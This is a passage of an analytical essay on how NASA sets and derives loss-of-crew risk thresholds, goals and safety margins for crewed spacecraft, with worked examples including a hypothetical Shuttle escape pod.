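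0.8 × 1/500 + 0.2 × 1/100 = 0.0036, or about 1 in 278

The capsule meets the build-to level of 1 in 270, but there is a one-in-five chance that its true risk is 1 in 100, well above the threshold. If NASA had required 90 per cent confidence that the risk was below 1 in 150, the capsule would not have met the requirement.

The mean is useful because it is the probability, given what the analysts know, that the crew will die or suffer permanent disability on the next flight. Here it is 1 in 278, and an astronaut deciding whether to board has no better single figure. The mean also reflects bad possibilities, and in the example the 20 per cent chance of a poor valve contributes more than half of it. But a programme commits to many flights of the same design, and if the valve is bad, it is bad on all of them. A manager cannot tell from the mean alone how likely that is or how much a test of the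 valve would be worth. In its rules, NASA asks programmes to specify a degree of certainty along with the limit, so a programme could add a confidence requirement.

The rules set no rate at which a vehicle must approach the goal. Moving from the threshold of 1 in 150 to the goal of 1 in 750 means cutting the risk by a factor of five. The Shuttle's risk halved about every 40 flights on average, and at that rate a vehicle would need about 93 flights to reach the goal. At 17 flights a decade, this would take more than 50 years, far longer than the station was expected to last.

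The estimate is rough, because engineers can also find faults in ground tests and on cargo flights, and a vehicle might start well below the threshold. Still, it suggests that a station vehicle could remain in the improvement range for its entire service life unless its managers worked much faster than the Shuttle's did.

### The panel's objection to the numbers

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel liked the use of several levels, because safety is not simply a matter of "safe" or "unsafe" and knowledge of a system should grow as people use it. But it did not like the values, which it thought "may not be as safe as modern technology can and should provide". The Shuttle was a complicated vehicle with many kinds of mission, no abort system, and a 30-year-old design, so the panel had expected a much larger improvement from a modern replacement, particularly since NASA might fly the new systems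 for another 30 years.

It also worried that the criteria reflected only "theoretical safety as determined by analyses". It said that unknown hazards had historically made up most of the risk of human spaceflight, so designers needed to leave substantial margin for them. If the calculated limits were lenient to begin with, the actual risk might be no lower than before.

The first complaint is more justified for the threshold than for the goal. The threshold of 1 in 150 is only about 1.7 times better than the Shuttle's final risk of 1 in 90, but the goal of 1 in 750 is more than eight times better. The comparison also leaves out the length of the missions. A Shuttle flight usually lasted no more than about two weeks, whereas a capsule may stay at the station for seven months, during which debris can strike it and its equipment can deteriorate. If two missions carry the same total risk, the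 longer one has a lower risk per day.

The panel recommended that NASA reconsider whether its numbers represented the best safety that a purpose-built spacecraft could reasonably provide. This is close to asking whether the threshold itself, rather than the vehicle, is as safe as reasonably practicable. Designers already have a separate duty to make the vehicle as safe as reasonably practicable. A lenient threshold therefore does limited harm if the acquirer enforces that duty, but the panel's objection is hard to answer if the acquirer checks only that the vehicle meets the threshold.

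The panel also wanted NASA to document its reasons for choosing each level, and to explain the levels to outsiders by comparing them with other risks that people had accepted. It asked for levels that would encourage continuous improvement, and for a process to decide which improvements a programme should make. These requests addressed a weakness in the scheme. Programmes had to keep improving but had no deadline, so NASA needed another way to judge whether they were doing enough.

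### Which vehicle the estimate describes

By December 2011 NASA had a policy, but its safety office was still working out how to apply it. Groen listed three possible bases for calculating a vehicle's risk, which could produce very different estimates for the same design. The figures in the last column are invented.

| Basis | Assumption | Estimated P(LOC) of an imaginary capsule |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | No flight has yet demonstrated the system | 1 in 100 |
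| Operational flight | Flights have validated the system's ability to do its mission | 1 in 200 |
| Design capability | Only risks that nobody can control remain | 1 in 500 |

Random conditions and events, such as the failure of a sound part or a strike by a piece of debris, contribute a risk of 1 in 500 in all three rows of the example. The rows differ because of mistakes that affect every flight, such as a wrong assumption about how hot a valve will get. These add 1 in 125 on the first flight and about 1 in 330 once the capsule is operational. By the last row, engineers have found and corrected them all.

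With a threshold of 1 in 150, the capsule fails on the first basis and passes on the other two. The threshold applies to a system entering service, so it should not be compared with an estimate for the mature design. Groen reports, however, that past programmes had assumed a "mature system". A developer who did this would be comparing the risk of a mature vehicle with a limit that already allowed for an immature one.

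The first two bases can be hard to tell apart. A capsule that has flown cargo to the station several times will be less risky on its first crewed flight than an untried vehicle, but its life-support system and crew controls may still be new. Analysts then have to decide how much evidence the earlier flights provide about each part of the mission.

Groen described the high initial risk of new designs as a problem of communication as well as engineering. An agency that published a risk of 1 in 100 for its new capsule would look reckless beside one that published 1 in 500 for a similar capsule by assuming that every fault had been removed. Agencies that fear looking reckless are strongly tempted to use the lower figure, and similar fears had led NASA to stop calculating Apollo's risk.

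### Accidents that analysts cannot model

Groen also warned that even careful analysts could not explicitly model many accident scenarios. PRA works best when failures spread through connections that engineers designed. If a pump needs electricity, an analyst can trace what happens when the power fails. The accidents that analysts miss often spread in other ways. Dezfuli and colleagues point to organisational problems and to complex interactions that may have little to do with how the parts are meant to work together. Foam from the Shuttle's tank, for instance, had no function that involved the wing.

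Tests of separate subsystems tend not to reveal such interactions. A test of the whole vehicle in realistic conditions might, but it usually costs too much to repeat often enough, so the interaction may stay hidden until it causes an accident.

NASA's engineers had not agreed on what to do about this. Groen mentions debate over allowances, discount factors and new types of model. An allowance, such as a safety margin, is the simplest of these, but someone still has to choose its size, and the best evidence comes from older vehicles that may have failed for different reasons.

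By their second amendment, the revised human-rating rules (NPR 8705.2B) required a spacecraft to meet probabilistic criteria derived from the agency's safety thresholds and goals. According to the accompanying explanation, calculated values depend on assumptions and are "not in themselves sufficient to determine that a system is safe". Meeting the criteria could therefore be only one part of the case for a vehicle, though a poor result could count against it.

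Groen expected decisions about accepting a system to depend strongly on other evidence, including design standards, quality programmes, tests and the control of individual hazards. Some of these guard against faults missing from the model. For example, an inspector may find a badly made weld that could have caused an accident no analyst had identified.

The number was still useful in design. According to Groen, the policy led programmes, to varying degrees, to consider the total risk to the crew, ask early how each major choice would affect it, and question whether traditional design rules suited new kinds of mission. Comparisons between designs are less vulnerable to gaps in the model than judgements of absolute safety. If an analyst omits a hazard that is equally likely in two designs, the estimated difference in risk between them is still correct.

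### The rules since 2011

NASA's *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017), or NPR 8705.2C, took effect in July 2017. NASA (2023) later copied its technical chapter into a separate standard, NASA-STD-8719.29, because agency policy no longer allowed directives to contain technical requirements. NASA describes the standard as a direct transfer that neither adds nor changes requirements.

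The central rule is worded exactly as in the amended NPR 8705.2B. It requires a spacecraft to meet numerical criteria, based on the agency's goals and thresholds, with a specified degree of certainty. The warning that a calculated value cannot establish safety by itself also remains. Neither the rule nor the definitions of threshold and goal contain a number. The head of the NASA directorate responsible for a mission proposes the levels, with reasons, and the Administrator approves them, so the figures for the station do not bind a mission to the Moon.

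The handbook treats the goal as a limit, but the standard calls it a "long-term target for repeatedly flown missions". In the standard, only the threshold marks a minimum tolerable level of safety. Under that wording, a mature vehicle with a risk of 1 in 400 has missed a target of 1 in 750 but has not exceeded a limit.

The central rule is also in some tension with the standard's introduction, where NASA writes that design teams "may be guided (directly or indirectly)" by goals and thresholds. The standard reserves "may" for optional things and "shall" for compulsory ones. The most likely reading is that teams may use the agency's figures as they choose when comparing designs, but must meet the specific criteria that the agency derives from those figures for the mission.

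The standard's general safety requirements do not include the duty to keep upgrading a vehicle that has not met its goal. NASA may not have abandoned this duty, since the standard covers spacecraft design, while the procedural rules cover how a programme is run after the design is complete. But an engineer who read only the standard would learn about the goal without learning that anyone has to work towards it.

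NASA has also kept a fixed minimum of redundancy. A spacecraft must survive at least one failure without a catastrophic event. Catastrophic events include the unplanned loss of a major part of the vehicle if that could lead to a death. Whether the spacecraft needs more protection, and whether the backup should work differently from the original, depends on analysis. The Russian Soyuz capsule, for example, can use a simpler, ballistic re-entry if its main attitude control fails. NASA exempts the main structure and the walls of pressure vessels, which designers cannot sensibly duplicate, as long as the designers follow approved standards and build in enough strength. Other exemptions need the agreement of independent technical authorities and the director of the Johnson Space Center.

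This minimum covers a risk that P(LOC) can hide. If a rocket explodes once in 300 launches and its escape system saves the crew nine times out of ten, explosions contribute only 1 in 3,000 to P(LOC), which might look acceptable. But the escape system does not count as a backup under the redundancy rule, because the explosion has still happened, so the designers also have to address the risk of the rocket exploding.

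NPR 8705.2C appears to still be in force alongside the standard. NASA's list of directives included a version with two amendments in May 2026, although its apparent expiry date was 10 July 2025. At least one other directive on the list was also past its listed date. In September 2026, NASA's page on human rating still named both documents.

Further changes are likely. When NASA issued the standard, it deferred many comments from its own experts to a future revision, which it wants to fit its plans for the Moon and Mars and its changing relations with private companies. In guidance on safety and mission success, NASA (2025) expects to rely less on compliance with prescribed requirements when it judges whether a risk is acceptable. The panel's point from 2009 also applies to that change, because NASA will have a greater need for an agreed meaning of "sufficiently safe" if it prescribes fewer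 requirements.

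## A hypothetical crew vehicle: deriving the numbers

NASA set its limits for flights to the space station before it had a method for deciding how large a safety margin should be. It published one in 2014, in Volume 2 of its handbook, and worked out every number for a hypothetical spacecraft that will carry crews to low Earth orbit. The results are a threshold of 1 in 125, a goal of 1 in 500, and an initial limit of 1 in 250 on the risk that the provider calculates. NASA offers the example "to illustrate a method and manner of thinking" and does not argue for particular values. It accepts that other readings of the same data may be equally valid.

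The method starts from two quantities. K is the vehicle's known risk before its first flight, which analysts can estimate by PRA. F is the safety performance factor, the total risk at that moment divided by the known risk. From these:

total risk = F × K

safety margin = (F − 1) × K

If K is 1 in 500 and F is 5, the total risk is 1 in 100, and accidents that the analysts missed or underestimated account for four-fifths of it. Nobody can calculate F for a new vehicle, so the acquirer has to infer it from the history of other vehicles.

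Spacecraft designers already keep part of the permitted launch mass in reserve because designs tend to grow heavier, and they budget enough money and time to be 70 per cent confident of staying within both. But according to Benjamin and colleagues, traditional safety policies for spacecraft, reactors and nuclear weapons encouraged PRA without requiring any reserve when officials compared the result with a limit. NASA's new margin is less cautious than its reserves of money and time because it is only a best estimate of the missing risk. NASA thought a high-confidence figure for something so uncertain would be hard to justify. A programme that uses its whole allowance therefore has no reserve left if F is too low.

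### Evidence from early rockets

One value of F comes from the Shuttle. For others, Benjamin and colleagues used data on rockets that had failed often enough for statistics to be useful. Worldwide, 390 of 4,378 launches failed between 1957 and 1999. Across 19 types of rocket, about 28 per cent of the earliest launches failed, compared with a long-run average of about 7 per cent.

They looked more closely at three families. The Soviet Union developed Soyuz and Molniya, two closely related rockets, under extreme time pressure early in the Cold War. The United States developed Atlas in the same period under somewhat less pressure. Delta was an improved version of an earlier American rocket, Thor, whose first five flights had all failed. Delta's designers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Delta's first flight also failed, but the next 22 succeeded.

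Benjamin and colleagues estimated a rocket's failure rate at a given time by counting how many launches it took to reach ten failures. Atlas failed ten times in its first 19 launches, so its initial failure rate was 10/19, or 0.53. They then divided each rocket's initial rate into known risk and the rest.

| Rocket | Failures in first 5 launches | Failures by 1999 | Initial total risk ÷ initial known risk | Initial known risk ÷ mature risk |
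|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya | 3 | 88 of 1,573 | About 10 | 2.0 |
| Atlas | 3 | 39 of 297 | About 3 | 1.6 |
| Delta | 1 | 14 of 271 | About 1 | 1.7 |

The safety performance factor in the fourth column depends on what "known" means for these rockets. Nobody carried out a PRA for the early programmes, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the known risk from the way the failure rate later levelled off. This method counts almost any fault that engineers removed early as one they had missed or underestimated. But engineers may have known about some of these faults and had no time to fix them, particularly in the Soviet programme. If so, the figure of 10 overstates how much risk a competent analysis would have missed.

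The initial failure rates are also uncertain. Benjamin and colleagues note that other statistical methods give significantly higher and lower values for the same launches. They chose the ten-failure count mainly to compare rockets, a less demanding task than setting a safety limit.

### Choosing the factor

Benjamin and colleagues turned this evidence into guidelines, which NASA includes in the handbook. The acquirer finds the table row that best describes how the provider is designing and managing the vehicle. "Novelty" covers new technology, new combinations of existing technology, designs scaled beyond what engineers understand, and tight coupling, in which trouble in one part spreads quickly to others.

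| Factor | Time pressure | Priorities | Management | Design | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Any | Any | The same or an equivalent system has completed at least 125 flights and its risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta, Soyuz and Molniya after 125 flights |
| 2 | Mild at most | Safety above cost and schedule | Inclusive | No significant novelty | Delta |
| 3 | Moderate or greater | Cost and schedule at least equal to safety | Tends to be hierarchical | Significant novelty | Atlas |
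| 3 | Significant | Safety above cost and schedule | Inclusive | Novelty | Shuttle, recalculated as if it had been improved earlier |
| 5 | Significant | Cost or schedule at least equal to safety | Tends to be hierarchical | Novelty | Shuttle |
| 10 | Extreme | Cost or schedule well above safety | Highly hierarchical | Novelty well beyond existing knowledge | Soyuz and Molniya |

The conditions come largely from research on accidents. In one established method for analysing human error, people who are constantly short of time are up to five times as likely to make a mistake. Hierarchy matters because a junior engineer who notices a problem may be unable to tell anyone who can act on it. Benjamin and colleagues also blame divided responsibility without proper oversight. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one organisation had written software in metric units while another entered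 data in Imperial ones. Divided responsibility is not in the table, which is odd because NASA buys its spacecraft from contractors.

The evidence for individual rows is thin. The factor of 2 relies on Delta, whose own ratio was about 1. The second row for a factor of 3 relies on a hypothetical Shuttle. In the first version of the guidelines, from June 2014, Benjamin and colleagues based this row on what the Shuttle's early results would have been if managers had put safety first. By November, they based it on what those results would have been if the improvements made after the Columbia accident had been in place from the start, but they kept the factor at 3.

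The factor of 5 has a different problem. By definition, the safety performance factor describes a vehicle before its first flight, but the Shuttle's ratio of 5 comes from just before its 25th. For the first flight, the total risk of 1 in 12 and the known risk of 1 in 42 give a ratio of 3.5. The curves that Benjamin and colleagues fitted to the Shuttle's whole history start at 0.13 for total risk and 0.022 for known risk, a ratio of about 6. Shuttle data could therefore support a factor anywhere from 3.5 to about 6.

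NASA also cites Guarro's *Quantitative Launch and Space Transport Vehicle Reliability and Safety Requirements* (2014) for factors of 10 and above. The paper compares predictions for the American Titan IV rocket with its record. Excluding the upper stage, the published design estimate was 1 failure in 400 launches, but the rocket failed twice in 39, about 20 times as often. With one type of upper stage, the estimate was 1 in 68, but 2 of 16 missions failed. Guarro attributes the gap to the industry's estimating method, which counts random failures of parts but leaves out mistakes in design and manufacture. Random failures caused none of the known losses in American launches from 1957 to early 2011.

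Titan IV is poor evidence for a factor of 10 because its estimate left out the main causes of failure. NASA's factors apply only when K comes from a thorough analysis whose results are consistent with experience of similar systems.

Other fields give broadly similar ratios. New hydro-mechanical equipment failed up to 12 times as often as mature equipment in one set of data, and new US Army systems failed up to 6 times as often. Benjamin and colleagues attribute a factor of 2 in each case to improving technology, which leaves ratios of about 6 and 3. They also note that Apollo, the Shuttle and two space telescopes cost between three and five times their original estimates after inflation, and suspect that the same pressures produce both unexpected costs and dangers. This evidence is reasonable support for raising a new vehicle's calculated risk severalfold, but much weaker support for choosing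 a multiplier of 3 over 5.

### The threshold

NASA begins with the Shuttle's known risk before its first flight, which it rounds to 0.02. It assumes the provider develops the new vehicle under moderate time pressure, puts safety above cost and schedule, and uses significantly new technology. NASA chooses a factor of 2. For a vehicle whose crew could not escape a failing rocket, this would give a threshold of 0.02 × 2 = 0.04, or 1 in 25.

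NASA's human-rating rules require new crewed vehicles to have a launch abort system, which carries the crew away from a failing rocket. Analysts at NASA's Ames Research Center had studied such a system for Ares 1, a rocket the agency was planning at the time. They simulated a long list of launch accidents, including the blast, heat and fragments that might kill the crew even after a successful escape, and found that the system would save the crew about 80 per cent of the time. The remaining risk is 0.2 of what it was, so:

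threshold = 0.02 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 1 in 125

The figure of 0.2 is too low if it has to cover the whole mission. A launch abort system cannot help in orbit or during re-entry, and NASA estimates that these phases accounted for 23 per cent of the Shuttle's known risk. It calculates that allowing for them raises 0.2 only to 0.24, and ignores the difference as too small to matter. But that calculation adds 23 per cent to the risk that remains after the escape system has done its work. The 23 per cent is a share of the original risk, and the escape system leaves all of it untouched:

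0.77 × 0.2 + 0.23 × 1 = 0.384

With this correction the threshold is about 0.015, or 1 in 65, nearly twice as lenient. The share may be larger than 23 per cent, since the three probabilities NASA lists as the source of that figure add up to 45 per cent of the total. But a capsule would not necessarily have all of the Shuttle's problems after launch. About half of NASA's 23 per cent came from the power units that drove the orbiter's hydraulics during re-entry, and a capsule has no wing flaps for hydraulics to move. A better calculation would use an estimate of the capsule's own risk in orbit and during its return.

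NASA also applies the 0.2 to unforeseen accidents, although the Ames analysts could simulate only accidents they had thought of. An escape system might have saved the crew of Challenger but could not have saved the crew of Columbia, who died during re-entry.

### The goal and the declining requirement

For the goal, NASA assumes that a mature vehicle has no significant missed risks left and that its known risk has halved. The halving is roughly what the Shuttle and the three rocket families achieved. The goal is therefore half the initial known risk:

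goal = ½ × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

Under these rules the threshold is always 2F times the goal, or four times the goal here. NASA's actual threshold for station flights is five times its goal, which would correspond to an F of 2.5.

The provider can calculate only the known risk, so it needs a limit that applies to known risk alone. NASA calls this the safety performance requirement, and the acquirer obtains it by dividing the threshold by the factor:

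initial requirement = 0.008 ÷ 2 = 0.004, or 1 in 250

The requirement then tightens until it equals the goal after about 125 flights, by which time the risk of the Shuttle and the older rockets had roughly levelled off. After N flights it is:

requirement = 0.004 × e^(−0.0055N)

The decay rate is correct. A quantity that halves in 125 flights falls at a rate of ln 2 ÷ 125, or 0.00555 per flight, and the formula gives 0.00201 at N = 125. The rate also looks realistic, since the Shuttle's known risk fell at about 0.0060 per flight in the curve that Benjamin and colleagues fitted.

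NASA gives no matching formula for the total risk. If the total limit also falls at a steady rate, from 1 in 125 to 1 in 500, the margin shrinks as follows.

| Flights completed | Limit on known risk | Limit on total risk | Room for missed accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 250 |
| 50 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 218 | 1 in 640 |
| 100 | 1 in 435 | 1 in 379 | About 1 in 2,900 |
| 125 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | None |

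A margin of zero after 125 flights is hard to reconcile with the Shuttle's record. Just before its 87th flight, its total risk was still about three times its known risk, and the new foam on the tank was about to add more. NASA asks for positive evidence that the risk has levelled off before anyone uses a factor of 1. A fixed formula doesn't include that check, so an acquirer would need to restore some margin whenever the provider made a significant change to the vehicle.

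NASA gives a second set of numbers for a more hurried programme. Time pressure is significant, cost or schedule matters as much as safety, and the factor is 5. NASA specifies a threshold of 0.03 and a goal of 0.001 without deriving either. The initial requirement is 0.03 ÷ 5 = 0.006, or 1 in 167. It must fall to a sixth of that over 125 flights, at a rate of ln 6 ÷ 125, or 0.0143 per flight, which NASA rounds:

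requirement = 0.006 × e^(−0.014N)

The arithmetic is again correct, but the goal does not follow NASA's rule. The rule would set the goal at half the initial known risk, which is 0.003, or 1 in 333. NASA's figure is three times stricter. To meet it, the hurried programme would have to reduce its known risk more than twice as fast as the Shuttle programme did. An acquirer may have good reasons to demand that, but there is no historical basis for expecting it.

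### New technology and the wrong row

The main example does not fit the row that NASA uses for it. The imaginary vehicle has significantly new technology and a moderately tight schedule, while a factor of 2 is for vehicles with no significant novelty and mild time pressure at most. The closest match is the second row for factor 3, which describes an inclusive programme that puts safety first but is building something new in a hurry. With that factor:

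threshold = 0.02 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.012, or 1 in 83

If the escape system's multiplier is also 0.384 instead of 0.2, the threshold becomes 0.023, or 1 in 43. Two defensible corrections have nearly tripled the risk that NASA would tolerate, from 1 in 125 to 1 in 43, which supports NASA's warning against taking the values literally.

Neither correction changes the vehicle. The threshold rises because the acquirer is more pessimistic about the vehicle, though one might expect a pessimistic acquirer to demand more of the provider.

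### How the margin cancels out

The cause is a circularity in the example. If A is the fraction of the risk that remains after allowing for the escape system, NASA's two steps are:

threshold = K × F × A

requirement = threshold ÷ F = K × A

The factor introduced at the first step cancels at the second, so the provider has to meet the same requirement whether the acquirer thinks the analysts have missed half the risk or nine-tenths of it. The margin affects the requirement only if the acquirer sets the threshold independently of F. The table below shows both approaches for the hypothetical vehicle, with A at NASA's value of 0.2.

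| Factor | Threshold derived from the factor | Resulting requirement | Requirement if the threshold stays at 1 in 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 250 |
| 3 | 1 in 83 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 375 |
| 5 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 625 |
| 10 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 1,250 |

With a derived threshold, a badly managed provider gets a more lenient limit. A provider that rushed the work and ranked safety well below cost could lose one crew in 25 flights and still meet the threshold. With a fixed threshold, the same provider would have to show a known risk of 1 in 1,250, one-fifth of a careful provider's.

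NASA's approach has some merit because it aims for an achievable threshold, and a new vehicle built in a hurry is more dangerous than its analysts think. A limit that no such vehicle could meet might only encourage people to adjust the analysis. But K × F × A is a forecast of how dangerous the vehicle will be, and it cannot also settle how much danger is tolerable. NASA recognises this in its general advice on setting thresholds, where it tells acquirers to consult stakeholders, look at the record of existing systems, and weigh the risk against the rewards of the mission, as well as asking what is feasible.

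An acquirer can therefore avoid the circularity by first deciding what risk is tolerable and then dividing by F. NASA decided what was tolerable for the station in 2011, and its second set of numbers also begins with a given threshold. The forecast is still useful as a check. If the tolerable risk is 1 in 125 and the forecast for a hurried programme is 1 in 50, the acquirer needs a different design, a slower schedule or a better-run programme.

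### Who must justify the margin

The acquirer has to justify the requirement that the provider has to meet. Dezfuli and colleagues divide the acquirer's work between two bodies. A senior part of NASA decides the highest tolerable total risk. The NASA programme that manages the provider derives the requirement on known risk and justifies its choice of margin. The programme then combines the provider's argument with its own in a single safety case, which the senior body reviews.

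This leaves the judgement about missed risks to people who did not build the vehicle, which is sensible because a provider would always be tempted to argue for a small margin. But the managing programme is not neutral either, since much of the time pressure on a provider comes from NASA's own deadlines and budgets. To choose a factor of 5 over a factor of 3, programme officials may have to tell their superiors that the agency is pushing the provider too hard.

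If the calculated risk exceeds the requirement, the provider can improve the design or the programme can justify a smaller margin. Suppose the threshold is fixed at 1 in 125, the factor is 5, and the provider calculates a risk of 1 in 400. The design fails, because the requirement is 1 in 625. If NASA then relaxes the schedule, and the provider puts safety ahead of cost and gives its engineers a real say, the factor might drop to 3. The requirement would become 1 in 375, and the same design would pass. This gives both sides a reason to run the programme better. It also gives them a reason to exaggerate their improvements, because reorganising on paper costs less than redesigning hardware.

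The method can also penalise a provider for finding hazards. Suppose the requirement is 1 in 250, the calculated risk is 1 in 280, and an engineer discovers another way the vehicle could fail, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The calculated risk rises to 1 in 219 and the vehicle no longer complies, although its actual risk has not changed. Dezfuli and colleagues expect the provider to reduce the risk or refer the problem to higher management, which could relax the requirement if changes in the programme justified a smaller margin. That is the right response to a hazard, but a provider close to its limit has a motive to search less thoroughly. An acquirer could remove the motive by releasing a little of the margin for each hazard the provider reports, much as engineers draw on a mass reserve when a design gets heavier.

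A provider can also meet its requirement in a way that makes the factor wrong. NASA expresses missed risk as a multiple of known risk because a good safety measure usually reduces both. For example, the heat-shield inspections that followed the Columbia accident could reveal damage from micrometeoroids as well as from foam. NASA admits that this reasoning fails for narrow fixes. If known and missed risks are each 1 in 250, and the provider halves the known risk by correcting one specific fault, the total falls only from 1 in 125 to 1 in 167. Applying the old factor of 2 to the new known risk of 1 in 500 would give a total of 1 in 250.

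Flight experience is unlikely to reveal such an error in time. Guarro calculates that a rocket would have to fly 114 times without a failure to demonstrate 98 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence. By the same reasoning, the imaginary vehicle would need 287 flights without losing a crew to demonstrate that its risk was below 1 in 125, more than twice the Shuttle's 135 flights.

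## A crew escape pod: judging what is reasonably practicable

A vehicle that meets its limit on known risk must still be as safe as reasonably practicable. Calculations with thresholds and margins cannot show that it is, so someone has to decide which further improvements are worth their cost.

### The trade-off curve

On NASA's graph of alternative designs, the outer edge forms a curve. Moving along it to a safer design means spending more money, taking more time or carrying less payload. Dezfuli and colleagues reject some of the designs on this curve. A capsule that comes in well under budget is not as safe as reasonably practicable if the savings made it significantly less safe.

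Because the right region of the curve has no exact limits, engineers and managers must judge how far along the curve to go. Dezfuli and colleagues tell the decision maker to give safety more weight than cost, schedule or performance, but do not say how much more.

NASA's handbook gives two tests for a proposed safety improvement, and they can give different results. Under the first, engineers should make the improvement if its impact on everything else is "reasonable and acceptable". They chart the design's cost, launch date, mass and so on before and after the change, and check that each stays within its limit. Under the second, the sacrifice must not be disproportionate to the gain. Suppose a programme has $20 million left for safety, and a $19 million change would reduce the risk from 1 in 400 to 1 in 401. The change passes the first test but fails the second. NASA accepts that in practice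 nobody would make such a change.

One way to put a number on disproportion is a utility function, a formula that scores each combination of risk and cost according to a decision maker's stated preferences. NASA invents a manager with a threshold of 1 in 100 and $20 million to spend on improvements. If P is the total probability of loss and C is the cost in millions of dollars, the manager's score for any option costing up to $20 million is:

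score = −(3 + 2 log₁₀ P) × (1 − C/40)

Above $20 million, the second bracket becomes (3 − C/8), which falls five times as fast.

| Option | Total risk | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the system alone | 1 in 50 | Nothing | 0.40 |
| Modest improvement | 1 in 100 | $10 million | 0.75 |
| Large improvement | 1 in 1,000 | $22 million | 0.75 |

NASA calls the choice between the two improvements "a wash". This is odd for an agency that puts safety first, since spending another $12 million would remove nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The large improvement scores so badly because it costs $2 million more than the limit, and at $20 million it would have scored 1.5.

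The formula also fails at higher costs. At $24 million, every option scores zero, however safe it is, and above that, a more dangerous system scores higher than a safer one at the same price. A utility function can make a manager's preferences explicit and consistent without showing that they are reasonable.

### The escape pod

NASA's main example of the practicability duty is a hypothetical 1978 proposal to add a seven-person escape pod to the Space Shuttle. In this scenario, engineers have designed the Shuttle in detail but have not built any hardware. The pod must be able to bring the crew home from any stage of the flight, and is meant to protect them from accidents that analysts have missed or underestimated. NASA assumes that the engineers have a modern PRA and know from earlier rockets how large that missing risk can be.

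The example compares the Shuttle with the pod and without it.

| Measure | Limit | Without the pod | With the pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known P(LOC) | 1 in 500 | 1 in 63 | 1 in 625 |
| Total P(LOC) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 208 |
| Predicted programme cost | $66 billion | $50 billion | $53 billion |
| Maximum payload | At least 50,000 lb, or 55,000 lb with a reserve | 60,000 lb | 44,000 lb |

The safety threshold limits total risk. NASA reserves 80 per cent of it for missed accidents, which leaves 1 in 500 for known risk. NASA assumes that the pod would save the crew in 90 per cent of otherwise fatal accidents, but says a real project should calculate this figure more rigorously. The provider then multiplies the known risk by 3 to estimate the total. For cost, NASA starts from an acceptable total of $200 billion and reserves two-thirds of it, because about three-quarters of the real Shuttle's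 cost was unforeseen.

The pod therefore solves the safety problem at an affordable price but leaves the Shuttle unable to carry its required payload. NASA leaves the acquirer to decide whether a payload 12 per cent below the specification is practicable, and whether a tenfold reduction in risk outweighs the shortfall. If the acquirer decides against the pod, it must find another way to reduce the risk.

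The size of the shortfall is less certain than the example implies. An estimate based on an escape capsule for Apollo is about 1,650 lb per person, or 11,600 lb for seven people, yet NASA describes the pod's weight of 16,000 lb as "slightly less" than this estimate. A pod weighing 11,600 lb would leave a payload of 48,400 lb, only 3 per cent below the specification. But NASA ignores its own reserve when it measures the shortfall against 50,000 lb. Against 55,000 lb, which includes the reserve, the 44,000 lb payload left by a 16,000 lb pod is 20 per cent too small. A manager might well judge the pod practicable if it meant a 3 per cent loss but find a 20 per cent loss intolerable.

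The example also does not test practicability alone, because the Shuttle without the pod has almost five times the risk that the threshold allows. Without the pod, the Shuttle is unsafe as designed if the pod is practicable, and an inherently unsafe type of system if neither the pod nor anything else is. If the Shuttle's total risk were instead 1 in 150 without the pod and 1 in 1,500 with it, the threshold would allow it to fly either way, and only the practicability duty could require the pod. The acquirer would then have to say how much cargo a tenfold reduction in risk is worth.

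### Good practice as a minimum

Acquirers can avoid some of this weighing by asking what competent engineers already do. Everett, Dezfuli and Youngblood (2022), in *Modernizing NASA's Space Flight Safety and Mission Success (S&MS) Assurance Framework*, suggest that a system cannot be as safe as reasonably practicable unless its provider follows established good practice, mainly the technical and process standards that an industry has agreed on. A provider may achieve the purpose of a standard in another way if independent reviewers examine the alternative and the acquirer approves it. Following good practice is not sufficient, so the provider must also keep looking for improvements.

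British inspectors already work similarly. Under HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), employers must apply relevant good practice as a minimum, or show that the risks of another approach are no greater. "Good practice" here means a standard that HSE recognises as satisfying the law, which is usually less strict than "best practice".

Good practice may not be enough for a site where one accident could harm many people. The operator must review the site's accident scenarios, follow whatever good practice applies, and then consider whether any other measure would reduce the risk further. If the possible consequences are severe, HSE gives sound engineering more weight than arguments about the probability of failure, so a low calculated risk is a weak reason for leaving out a standard protection.

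This test would make part of the escape pod decision easier. NASA now requires launch abort systems on new crewed vehicles, and Everett and colleagues say an acquirer might consider one essential. By today's standards, the Shuttle's designers would have to provide some means of escape during launch before discussing payload. Good practice helps less with a pod that must also work in orbit and during re-entry, which a launch abort system doesn't have to do. The test is weakest for new kinds of vehicle, which may have few relevant standards.

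It can also become too strict. Nuclear Engineering International reported in February 2026 on a British government review that found the requirement to use relevant good practice "far too prescriptive". According to the review, companies and regulators often treat good practice as mandatory, and the standard then rises over time without a clear link to increased risk. The review would still keep the concept, which it describes as particularly useful for lower-hazard activities that lack detailed safety cases.

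NASA had already softened its own version in *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2025), which makes the minimum condition the "consideration" of good practice, including the best available technology. NASA also expects providers to give reasonable consideration to new methods that might be safer. This leaves more room for invention, but it is a much weaker minimum. A provider that considers a standard and rejects it as too expensive could pass the 2025 test and fail the 2022 one. The 2025 test constrains providers only if reviewers examine the reasons for each rejection.

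### How much value a mission could put at risk

A conventional cost-benefit analysis would compare the pod's cost with the dollar value of the astronauts' lives it would save. Suppose the Shuttle flies 135 times and its total risk stays at 1 in 21 without the pod and 1 in 208 with it. The pod would save nearly six crews, or about 41 people. The US Department of Health and Human Services uses a central value of $13.4 million per life for 2026, which makes the benefit about $550 million. The pod costs $3 billion, or 5.5 times as much, before counting the lost payload or adjusting for inflation.

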